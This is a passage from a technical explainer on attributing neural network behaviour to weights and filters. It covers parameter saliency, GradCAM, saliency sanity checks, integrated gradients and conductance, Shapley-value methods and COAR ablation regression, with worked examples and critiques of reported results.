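A full table of these second derivatives would have nearly four trillion entries for ResNet-50 and a standard colour image, but the method doesn't require one. Software can record the backward pass that produced the weight derivatives and then backpropagate through that record. This gives the required sum for every pixel at once, so the map takes seconds to compute.

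The two-neuron network from earlier shows what the second derivative picks up. Its output at input $x$ is $5x$, and the derivative of the output with respect to $w_1$ is $3x$. With the loss $\frac12(f-4)^2$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is $(5x-4)\times 3x$. Differentiating this with respect to $x$ at $x=1$ gives

$$15 + 3 = 18.$$

The 15 comes from the change in the network's error, and the 3 from the change in the activation that the weight multiplies. Only the second effect is specific to the weight, since a change in the error affects the derivatives of all the weights. Comparing the ten filters with the rest removes only part of this shared effect, because the scores are standardised.

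The map thus shows how sensitive the filters' saliency is to changes in the image, and that saliency is itself a measure of sensitivity. It doesn't show which direction of change would raise the filters' saliency, or how much of that saliency would remain without the highlighted object. Levin and colleagues had to mask parts of the photograph to find out.

### The shark and the killer whale

The photograph also contains a seal and a boat, and the map highlighted both. An obvious explanation is that the network mistook the seal for a killer whale. Levin and colleagues tested this by masking the seal, then tried other masks.

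| Part masked | Effect on ResNet-50's answer |
|---|---|
| The seal | "Killer whale" became less probable and the correct label more probable, but the answer was still wrong |
| The most salient areas, including the seal and the boat | The answer became "great white shark" |
| The same areas and their less salient surroundings | Confidence in the correct answer rose further |
| A person or a patch of water, neither of them salient | Confidence in "killer whale" rose above its original level |

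Levin and colleagues suggest that the network may associate the combination of a sea creature and a man-made structure with killer whales. They note that ImageNet's photographs of killer whales often include structures that look like the boat. The last row of the table shows that covering just any part of the photograph doesn't correct the answer.

Levin and colleagues also pasted the seal and the boat onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, all of which ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. A result this consistent is very unlikely to be chance, but the effect is small, and they don't report pasting anything else for comparison. Any pasted object might make the network less sure that it is looking at a shark, and some of the lost probability would probably go to "killer whale", since that is another large black-and-white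 sea animal.

The seal and the background may affect the network differently. In maps made with SmoothGrad, the noise-averaging variant, moderate noise made the sky less prominent and the seal more prominent. Levin and colleagues think that the noise disrupts the network's reliance on faint background cues, but that the seal still pushes it toward the answer "killer whale".

They recalculated the saliency of the original ten filters at each step of the masking. It fell gradually, ending 80% lower. They take this as confirmation that the highlighted regions cause the filters' high saliency.

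However, the masking also made the network's answer less wrong, which would lower saliency scores in general. Suppose that masking raises the probability of the true class from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of the wrong class from 0.75 to 0.35. The error vector becomes about half as long, and if nothing else changes, every filter's raw score also halves. For filter C in the earlier invented example, the standardised score would fall from 5 to about 1.1, a drop of 77%, even though the masking did nothing specific to that filter. Levin and colleagues don't report how much the saliency of other filters fell, so the 80% figure is consistent with either explanation.

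### Masking many images

Levin and colleagues repeated the masking on a larger scale, since a single photograph could have been a lucky choice. They trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training set, then collected images it misclassified from the other half, using only those for which ImageNet provides a box around the labelled object. They computed the saliency map for each image and masked the most salient regions, leaving the labelled object untouched.

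On average, masking raised the probability of the correct class and lowered that of the incorrect class (both $p<0.05$). Masking the same number of random pixels outside the object did not significantly change either probability ($p=0.854$ for the correct class and $p=0.695$ for the incorrect class).

This is better evidence than the shark example, because nobody chose the regions by looking at the photographs. It supports the claim that the map finds pixels outside the object that contribute to errors. However, Levin and colleagues report p-values but not the size of the improvement. Random pixels are also a weak control. If the pixels are scattered, masking them leaves every background object recognisable, while masking a salient region may hide a whole boat. Masking random patches of the same size and shape as the salient regions would be a fairer comparison.

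An even more useful control would be an ordinary saliency map, which uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. That map also depends on the true label and takes only one backward pass. If masking its brightest regions corrected as many errors, we would learn little more about the image by going through the filters.

### What GradCAM highlights instead

Levin and colleagues do compare their maps by eye with those from GradCAM, a popular method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed to locate the part of an image that supports a given class. It uses the activations of the last convolutional layer, where each filter $k$ produces a small grid of numbers $A^k$. The method averages the derivative of the class score $S_c$ over the grid's $Z$ positions,

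$$a_k^c = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

then uses these averages to combine the grids into one map:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k a_k^c A^k\right).$$

The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class's score. The resulting map is coarse (7 × 7 for ResNet-50 on a standard-sized image), but it differs clearly between classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found that earlier pixel-gradient methods produced nearly the same map for both animals.

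For misclassified images, Levin and colleagues gave GradCAM the network's predicted label. If the network had predicted another object in the photograph, both GradCAM and the filter-based map highlighted that object, GradCAM more precisely. If the photograph contained only the labelled object, GradCAM highlighted all of it, while the filter-based map highlighted particular features. In the shark photograph, the filter-based map gave much more weight to the boat and the sky than GradCAM did.

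These differences largely follow from what the two methods measure. GradCAM highlights pixels that support "killer whale", while the other map highlights pixels that affect how ten filters respond to the error. GradCAM also uses filters, but it combines all the filters in one layer and can't produce a map for an arbitrary set chosen from several layers. Levin and colleagues don't report masking the regions GradCAM highlights, so we don't know which map is better at finding the cause of a mistake.

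They used their own map to look for different types of mistake. They selected the misclassified images for which masking the most salient 5% of pixels raised confidence in the correct class by at least 25%. In many of these, the network had predicted another object in the photograph. Other mistakes involved the background, and in some cases the label was questionable and the network's prediction arguably better.

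Sometimes the salient pixels were on the labelled object. Masking a dog's ears helped the network identify the breed, and masking a ray's spots helped it identify the species. In other photographs, masking the object's salient pixels lowered confidence in the correct class. Levin and colleagues suggest this could be a way to find images where the object itself confuses the network. They present the categories as illustrations and don't count how often each occurs. A count would also be hard to generalise, because they selected the first group for its strong response to masking.

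### Testing the map on a randomised network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, can produce pictures much like some saliency maps. An observer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photo will accept an outline of the bird as confirmation.

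"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two checks. The model-randomisation check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the maps before and after. The data-randomisation check trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares the two networks' maps. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random.

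Levin and colleagues ran the first check on ResNet-50, randomising its last stage and then adding earlier stages until the whole network was random. The map changed, so they conclude that it depends on the model. This rules out the method being merely an edge detector, but it doesn't show that the map highlights the right pixels.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that maps made of random noise can get excellent scores on the model-randomisation check, because two unrelated patterns of noise don't resemble each other. It also reports that randomising a layer of ResNet-34 left many of its class scores correlated with the originals, because the network's skip connections copy activations past the random weights. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. The paper recommends using the check only to establish whether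 randomisation has any effect, never to rank methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the results depend on the task. On tasks designed to control for this, guided backpropagation also passed.

Levin and colleagues didn't run the data-randomisation check because they considered it inapplicable: parameter saliency is designed to investigate a trained network with particular weights. This isn't a very strong reason, since a network trained on shuffled labels also has particular weights, and we could compute its profiles in the same way. A practical difficulty is that a filter in one network has no counterpart in the other, so we would have to choose ten new filters, and that choice could itself change the map.

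### Evidence about filters or about image regions

Masking and pasting change the image but not the filters. The shark experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that the seal and the boat contributed to the wrong answer, but they don't show that this happened through the ten filters. The same regions could have affected the answer through thousands of other filters.

The choice of filters is also somewhat arbitrary, since Wang and Sato's extreme-value ranking would often select a different ten. Levin and colleagues describe the map as specific to the chosen filters but don't show maps for other sets of filters on the same photograph. If ten random filters from the same layers also highlighted the seal and the boat, we would learn something about the photograph from the map, but very little about the filters. This comparison would be a more relevant check than randomising the network.

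Even a map unique to the ten filters wouldn't show whether they caused the error. To test that, we could prune them and repeat the pasting experiment. If the seal and the boat then raised the probability of "killer whale" much less than before, and pruning ten other filters from the same layers didn't have this effect, the chosen filters would be part of how those objects lead the network to the wrong answer.

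## Averaging over weight settings and sharing credit

A single gradient and a single ablation can both miss a contribution completely. Suppose two sub-models produce the numbers $a$ and $b$, and the output is

$$f = \min(1,\;a+b)$$

with $a = b = 1$. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so small changes to $a$ or $b$ have no effect and both derivatives are zero. Removing one sub-model leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Removing both takes it from 1 to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use almost the same example with two inputs to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal can fail together.

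One way to divide credit between $a$ and $b$ is to raise both from 0 to 1 together and add up the effect of each along the way. When both equal $\alpha$, the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 until $\alpha = \frac12$ and 0 afterwards, so it averages $\frac12$ over the path. Multiplying this average by the change in $a$, which is 1, gives a contribution of $\frac12$. The same calculation gives $\frac12$ for $b$.

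The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's reward among its members, also gives each part $\frac12$. A part's Shapley value is the average change in output when that part is added, taken over every order of adding the parts one at a time. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then changes nothing.

The two methods disagree if the parts are unequal. With $b = 3$, either part alone is still enough:

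| Score | $a=1$, $b=1$ | $a=1$, $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Effect of removing one part | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Straight path from zero | ½ and ½ | ¼ and ¾ |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

On the path, $b$ always supplies three quarters of the sum, so it gets three quarters of the credit. The Shapley value does not depend on this share, because each part alone can produce the full output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds a similar disagreement for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, and calls the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

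The difference comes from what we count as one part. If we cut $a$ into 100 pieces of 0.01 and $b$ into 300, then add the pieces in random order, the first 100 pieces raise the output to 1 and the rest add nothing. On average, a quarter of those first 100 belong to $a$, so Shapley values for tiny pieces give the same credit as the straight path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) establishes this relationship for functions that meet some regularity conditions. We therefore have to decide whether to count a filter as one part or as thousands of separate weights.

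### Integrating over inputs to credit internal units

The best-known path method is integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It was designed for pixels. The path runs from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual image $x$, and pixel $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, the method replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. The contributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

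This completeness requires some smoothness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves completeness for functions with continuous derivatives, and for functions with corners if their slope is bounded and almost every point on each path has a derivative. A ReLU network has corners, but a path usually crosses them at isolated points. The derivative condition fails if the path runs along a corner, as it does for $\max(a,b)$ when $a$ and $b$ stay equal as they rise.

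The original paper also argued that integrated gradients was the only path method that treats symmetric inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies, so anyone who prefers the method on principle has to accept one of those sets.

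Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons and called the result conductance. They follow the credit for each pixel through a chosen neuron and add it up over all the pixels. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals a simpler expression,

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

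where $y$ is the neuron's activation. At each small step from the baseline to the image, we multiply the change in the activation by the output's derivative with respect to it. The conductances of the neurons in any one layer add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies this version to a transformer that ranks documents by how well they match a search query.

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines internal influence as the average of $\partial F/\partial y$ over a chosen set of inputs. The set can be one image, every image of a cat, or the line from a baseline to an image. Even on that line, internal influence differs from conductance because it leaves out $dy/d\alpha$, so it measures the output's average sensitivity to the neuron rather than the neuron's contribution to the change in output. Dhamdhere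 and colleagues give an example in which a neuron computes $y=-x$ and the output is $y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1.

Saliency maps of the input have a related trade-off. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that a map that scores only the input can't satisfy both completeness and weak dependence, a local notion of importance. The paper's method satisfies both by scoring neurons as well as pixels.

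Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the scores with ablation on 100 ImageNet photographs. For the ten top-ranked filters in each photograph, conductance correlated at 0.79 with the effect of removing the filter, internal influence at 0.49, and activation size at 0.07. But activation multiplied by its gradient, which needs no integration, reached 0.92. They argue that removing filters one at a time artificially favours that score. The redundant pair supports their argument, because gradients and single removals agree perfectly there even though neither is useful.

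Removing several neurons together should be a fairer test. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons at once from a network that reads handwritten digits, and compared the change in output with the sum of the removed neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the plain gradient multiplied by the change in activation, though conductance took about 40 times as long. DeepLIFT, a faster method from the 2017 paper with the redundant inputs, had an error of 145.7. Completeness guarantees the right total only when every neuron in the layer is removed, and it gave conductance no advantage over the gradient method when only some were removed. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that the two methods may not perform equally elsewhere, because plain gradients fail in flat regions.

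### Integrating over the weights

In all these methods, the weights stay fixed and the input changes. A neuron whose activation stays constant all the way from the black image to the photograph has zero conductance, even if the output would collapse without it. Conductance explains why one network responds differently to two inputs. To explain the contribution of the weights, we can keep the input fixed and integrate between two sets of weights instead:

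$$A_i = (\theta_i-\theta'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x;\,\theta'+\alpha(\theta-\theta'))}{\partial\theta_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\theta'$ is the baseline network. The scores add up to $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta')$ if the function meets the smoothness conditions, all the credited parameters move along the same path, and we keep the signs and the factor $\theta_i-\theta'_i$. Giving each sub-model a separate path loses this property. In the redundant pair, raising $a$ alone while $b$ stays at 1 never changes the output, and neither does raising $b$ while $a$ stays at 1, so both parts score zero and the total falls short by 1.

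Setting every baseline weight to zero seems natural, but for a bias-free ReLU network it adds surprisingly little. If the network has $K$ layers and we multiply every weight by $\alpha$, the output is multiplied by $\alpha^K$ and each weight's derivative by $\alpha^{K-1}$. The average of $\alpha^{K-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/K$, so

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K}\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

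This is the gradient-times-parameter score divided by the number of layers. In the earlier two-neuron network, the scores 6, 6, −1 and −1 become 3, 3, −½ and −½, which add up to the output of 5. Integration corrects the double counting but can't change the ranking. It helps with the redundant pair only because the cap stays at 1 while $a$ and $b$ shrink. In a real network, fixed biases and normalisation steps can have a similar effect.

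If we shrink only one sub-model to zero, the total credit its weights receive is exactly the effect of ablating it. Running the network once without the sub-model gives the same total with less computation, but the integral also divides that total among the weights. For example, when both of neuron 1's weights shrink together, each receives 3, and removing the neuron lowers the output by 6.

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, use this kind of path to choose which neurons to prune. They repeatedly multiply a neuron's weights $W$ by a number such as 0.95 and add up

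$$\sum_s \|\mu^sW\|\,\|\nabla_{\mu^sW}F\|,$$

where $\mu$ is that number and $s$ counts the steps. Because this formula uses norms, positive and negative effects can't cancel, and the scores aren't complete. It does catch neurons whose gradient is small at first but rises as they shrink, which Yvinec and colleagues observed in a 56-layer image classifier.

They tested it on that classifier, which had an accuracy of 93.5% on CIFAR-10. After they removed 85% of the parameters, accuracy was 92.8% with the integrated score and 90.3% with a single gradient multiplied by the weights' norm. After they removed 90%, accuracy was 85.4% with the integrated score and 10%, no better than guessing, with the single gradient. Integration therefore matters most under heavy pruning. But they say they measured these results before any fine-tuning, and elsewhere they report only 92.6% after pruning 85% of the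 parameters and fine-tuning for 1,000 steps. Since fine-tuning should help, the exact figures may not be reliable.

Their method would also score both halves of the redundant pair at zero. This doesn't hurt pruning, because they recompute the scores after each removal. Once $a$ is gone, shrinking $b$ lowers the output, so $b$ gets a positive score. But the initial scores of zero would be wrong as an explanation of the original network.

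Training provides another path through weight space. Loss Change Allocation, from Lan, Liu and colleagues, in *LCA* (2019), starts at the random initial weights and follows the weights through every training step. At step $t$, parameter $i$ receives approximately

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L(\theta_t)}{\partial\theta_i}\,(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the whole training set. A negative value means that the parameter's movement lowered the loss. Adding the values over all parameters and steps gives the total change in loss, apart from a numerical error that they keep below 1% by also calculating gradients partway through each step.

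Lan and colleagues found that only 50% to 58% of the parameters helped in an average step, depending on the network and training method. Some whole layers raised the loss over the course of training. Training produced every network on this path, whereas a straight path to zero passes through networks that nobody trained. Any path between the same two endpoints would give the same total change, but each parameter's share could differ. The method explains how training lowered the average loss, so explaining one prediction would mean replacing $L$ with the output for that input.

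### Sampling inputs and weights together

Payne and colleagues average gradients over a region instead of a path. They choose a set of inputs $S_x$ and a ball of possible parameter values $S_\theta$ centred on the trained values. The radius of the ball determines how far the samples may stray. Their basic score is the average gradient over all the combinations,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in S_x,\;\theta\in S_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)\right].$$

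They call this measure Integrated Gradients, but it averages sensitivity over a neighbourhood and leaves out the distance factor that makes the original method complete. They calculate three other measures from the same samples. Gradient Variance is the spread of the gradients. Stability, which is an average cosine, and Consistency both lie between −1 and 1. All four measures score each weight and bias separately.

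The scores depend heavily on the sampling radius. In the redundant pair, $(1,1)$ lies about 0.71 from the line $a+b=1$, where the output starts to respond. If we sample $a$ and $b$ together with a smaller radius, both average gradients are still zero. As the radius grows without limit, about half the samples fall below the line and both averages approach ½. We would get ½ for any starting values of $a$ and $b$, even if one were zero, so this result doesn't show that the method has divided credit correctly. In some experiments, Payne and colleagues use a radius of 10,000, at which a weight's trained value can have very little effect on its score.

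In their main test, they set the highest-scoring weights and biases to zero, taking the same proportion from every layer except the last, and compared the damage with that from random pruning. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, with 32 sampled inputs and 32 sampled parameter settings. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

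On both networks, Integrated Gradients and Gradient Variance found important parameters at all three radii tested. Stability found important parameters at a large radius and unimportant ones at a small radius, while Consistency was useful only at large radii. The scores therefore contain some information about importance. But random pruning is an easy baseline to beat, and Payne and colleagues don't compare their scores with an ordinary gradient or with weight size, so we can't tell whether sampling the weights improved the ranking.

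Payne and colleagues also restricted the sampled inputs to one CIFAR-10 class and pruned the parameters that scored highest for it. The F1 score for that class fell to zero, while the overall score stayed at about 0.60. They call this a "resounding success" and suggest using the method to make networks forget a class. However, if the overall score is an equal average over the ten classes, it could be as high as 0.90 with one class at zero, and a score of 0.60 means that the other nine average only about 0.67. The result also comes from the two most selective experiments, so pruning for a typical class would probably be less selective.

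Payne and colleagues' belief that theirs is the first method to use "the gradient landscape of the parameter space" to explain each weight and bias is too broad. Levin and colleagues had already scored every weight by its gradient, and they tried averaging those gradients over noisy copies of an image. Lan and colleagues had integrated gradients through parameter space and given each parameter its own share of the credit. Yvinec and colleagues had integrated gradients while shrinking weights to zero, though for pruning. Payne and colleagues cite none of these three. It is more plausible that theirs is the first method to average over a joint sample of inputs and nearby parameter values, since none of the three does so.

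### Shapley values for filters and parameters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat a network's filters as players in a cooperative game. The reward $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the filters in $S$ are working. They replace the output of every other filter with its average over a set of validation images, which removes the information it carries but keeps the typical signal level. Filter $i$'s Shapley value is

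$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi\left[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of filters, $\pi$ runs over every order of adding them, and $S_\pi^i$ contains the filters that come before $i$.

This is the only complete way to divide the reward that meets three conditions: a filter that never changes the performance gets zero, two filters that are always interchangeable get equal values, and a filter's value for the sum of two rewards is the sum of its values for each. Because of the third condition, a filter's value for accuracy over a dataset is the average of its values for the individual images.

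Calculating the formula exactly is impossible for thousands of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou approximate it in three ways:

- They sample random orders instead of using all of them.
- They remove filters in each sampled order until performance drops below a threshold, then give the remaining filters zero credit for that order.
- They keep a confidence interval for each filter and go on sampling only those that might or might not belong in the top 100. This is a multi-armed bandit method, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

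On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and stopping early reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten. The method still takes far more computation than one backward pass. Early stopping also shows which subsets of filters contribute most to the Shapley value. If a network stops working after losing a modest share of its filters, most possible subsets contribute almost nothing, and the Shapley value mainly measures a filter's effect in lightly damaged networks.

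The method was good at finding filters critical to the network's accuracy. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, and removing the top 10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about 30 filters to lower accuracy to chance, and twice as many when they ranked filters by conductance, which they describe as requiring a similar amount of computation.

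They also looked for filters with negative values, which lower performance. A SqueezeNet trained to label faces as male or female was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a benchmark balanced by sex and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9%, and overall accuracy on the benchmark rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised overall accuracy to only 88.7%.

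Filter dropout switches off random filters during training, which encourages redundancy. In a version of SqueezeNet trained this way, the values were closer to zero and removing important filters did less damage. Credit sharing should have this effect, since three filters that can each do the same job alone each receive a third of the credit. Sharing credit is less suitable for pruning, where we want to know that two of the three can be removed. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* finds that Shapley values systematically overweight redundant parameters.

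Others have nevertheless used Shapley values to compress models. *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide which experts to remove from a language model. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies Ghorbani and Zou's bandit method to networks that learn several tasks in turn.

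Sampling orders is hopeless if every parameter of a language model is a player. Chu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MODEL SHAPLEY*, avoid it with a second-order approximation that needs only one backpropagation. A general derivation shows why this is possible. If the loss is quadratic, deleting a set of parameters changes it by a sum of individual effects and pairwise interactions. The Shapley value gives each parameter its individual effect and half of every interaction it takes part in:

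$$\phi_i = -\theta_i g_i+\frac12 h_{ii}\theta_i^2+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}h_{ij}\theta_i\theta_j.$$

A positive value here means that deleting the weight raises the loss. In the two-neuron network with a target of 5, deleting $w_1$ alone raised the loss by 18, deleting $w_2$ alone raised it by 0.5, and the interaction was −6. Splitting the interaction equally between the two weights gives them values of 15 and −2.5, which add up to 12.5, the exact effect of deleting both.

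The table of second derivatives is too large for a language model, so Chu and colleagues approximate it with blocks of the Fisher information, which are built from products of first derivatives. They report that the resulting scores helped them choose parameters for fine-tuning and compression, with only modest extra computation.

The approximation is fast but can be inaccurate. At $a=b=1$, the first and second derivatives of $\min(1,a+b)$ are all zero, so a second-order approximation gives both parts a value of zero, although the true Shapley value of each is ½. An approximation based only on derivatives at the trained weights can account for interactions that appear in the local curvature, but it can't detect that two parts are redundant if the function is flat near those weights and changes only farther away.

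## Estimating contributions by ablating many sub-models at once

Running the network with two sub-models removed together can show that they are redundant, which derivatives at the trained weights can't. $N$ sub-models have $2^N$ subsets, so we can't try them all. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) ablates a random sample of subsets and fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output when the others are ablated. Its algorithm is COAR ("component attribution via regression"), where a component is a sub-model.

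### A linear model for one input

Let $f(z,C')$ be the network's output on example $z$ after ablating the set of sub-models $C'$. A component attribution gives each sub-model a coefficient $w_i$ and predicts the output by adding up the coefficients of the sub-models that are still intact:

$$f(z,C') \approx b+\sum_{i\notin C'} w_i.$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of sub-model $i$. The formula predicts that ablating sub-model $i$ lowers the output by $w_i$, regardless of which other sub-models are ablated. The intercept $b$ is the predicted output when every sub-model is ablated.

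For classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the correct-class margin as the output. This is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. They ablate $m$ random subsets $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and choose the coefficients and intercept that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(b+\sum_{i\notin C_j}w_i-f(z,C_j)\right)^2.$$

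In pseudocode:

```
# for one example z and N sub-models
for j = 1 to m:
    C = random set of alpha * N sub-models
    set the parameters of every sub-model in C to zero
    y[j] = correct-class margin of the ablated network on z
    for each sub-model i:
        X[j, i] = 0 if i is in C, otherwise 1
    restore the parameters
fit y ≈ b + X w by least squares
return w, b
```

The redundant pair, whose output is $\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, has only four subsets, so we can fit to all of them. Least squares gives each part a coefficient of 0.5 and sets the intercept to 0.25.

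| Intact parts | Actual output | Predicted output | Error (actual − predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| $a$ only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $b$ only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Both parts now get credit, unlike with derivatives or single ablations. But every prediction is off by 0.25, and more data won't help, because a linear model has to predict the same drop for removing $a$ whether or not $b$ is present. The actual drop is 0 when $b$ is present and 1 when it is absent.

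### How the ablated fraction changes the coefficients

Weighting the four subsets equally in the fit means that each part is missing half the time. COAR usually ablates only 5% or 10% of a network, which changes the coefficients. Suppose each part is missing with probability $p$. Removing $a$ matters only when $b$ is also missing, so the coefficient of $a$ is $p$. At $p=0.05$, each part gets a coefficient of 0.05, even though removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

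The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Let $u_i$ be the drop in output from ablating sub-model $i$ alone, and $v_{ij}$ the extra drop from ablating $i$ and $j$ together. If there are no interactions among three or more sub-models, and each is missing independently with probability $p$, the best linear fit has

$$w_i = u_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}v_{ij}.$$

As $p$ approaches zero, the coefficient approaches $u_i$, the score from ablating one sub-model at a time (leave-one-out). Averaging the coefficient over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is ½ for each half of the redundant pair. COAR's coefficients therefore measure contributions to a network that is already missing a fraction of its parts, and they needn't add up to the output.

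Shah and colleagues found this dependence in practice. They fitted attributions for ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated and again with 10%. The attributions fitted at 5% better predicted the effects of small ablations, and those fitted at 10% better predicted the effects of large ones.

### Predicting ablations that weren't used in the fit

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. A sub-model is a convolutional filter in the first two and one row of a weight matrix in the third, a transformer called ViT-B/16.

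| Network | Training data | Sub-models | Fraction ablated per run | Runs per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

For each test image, they ablated new random subsets and calculated the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual margins. A correlation of 1 means the predictions increase linearly with the actual margins. They averaged the correlations over the test images.

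They compared COAR with four other scores: leave-one-out, gradient-times-parameter, conductance and internal influence. They used each score as the coefficients of a linear model. Leave-one-out needs one run per sub-model, and gradient-times-parameter approximates it with a single backward pass. The table shows the average correlations, with an asterisk where the ablated fraction matches the one used to fit COAR.

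| Network | Fraction ablated | COAR | Leave-one-out | Gradient-times-parameter | Conductance | Internal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10%* | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 5%* | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
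| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5%* | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Leave-one-out measures each $u_i$ exactly but omits interactions. Ablating 5% of ResNet-50 removes 1,136 filters, which form about 645,000 pairs. Doubling the fraction doubles the number of individual effects but roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so predictions that omit the pairs get worse. COAR also has no separate terms for pairs, but its coefficients include their average effect. Gradient-times-parameter omits interactions too, and its estimates of individual effects are inaccurate wherever the output doesn't change linearly as a sub-model shrinks to zero.

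The very low correlations for conductance and internal influence are less surprising given that both scores come from changing the input while the weights stay fixed, and that Shah and colleagues had to adapt them to this task.

COAR has an advantage in this test because it is fitted to random ablations and then predicts the effects of similar ones. If the task were to predict the effect of removing one filter, leave-one-out would be perfect by definition. The results show that a linear formula can summarise how a network responds to random ablations, but not that each coefficient is the only correct measure of a filter's contribution. Random subsets also do not test how well the formula predicts the effects of adversarial ablations, where the sets are chosen to make it fail.

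Correlation is also a lenient measure because it ignores scale. Predictions that were all exactly ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.65 for ResNet-50 means that, even after the best rescaling, the predictions account for only about 42% of the variation in the margin.

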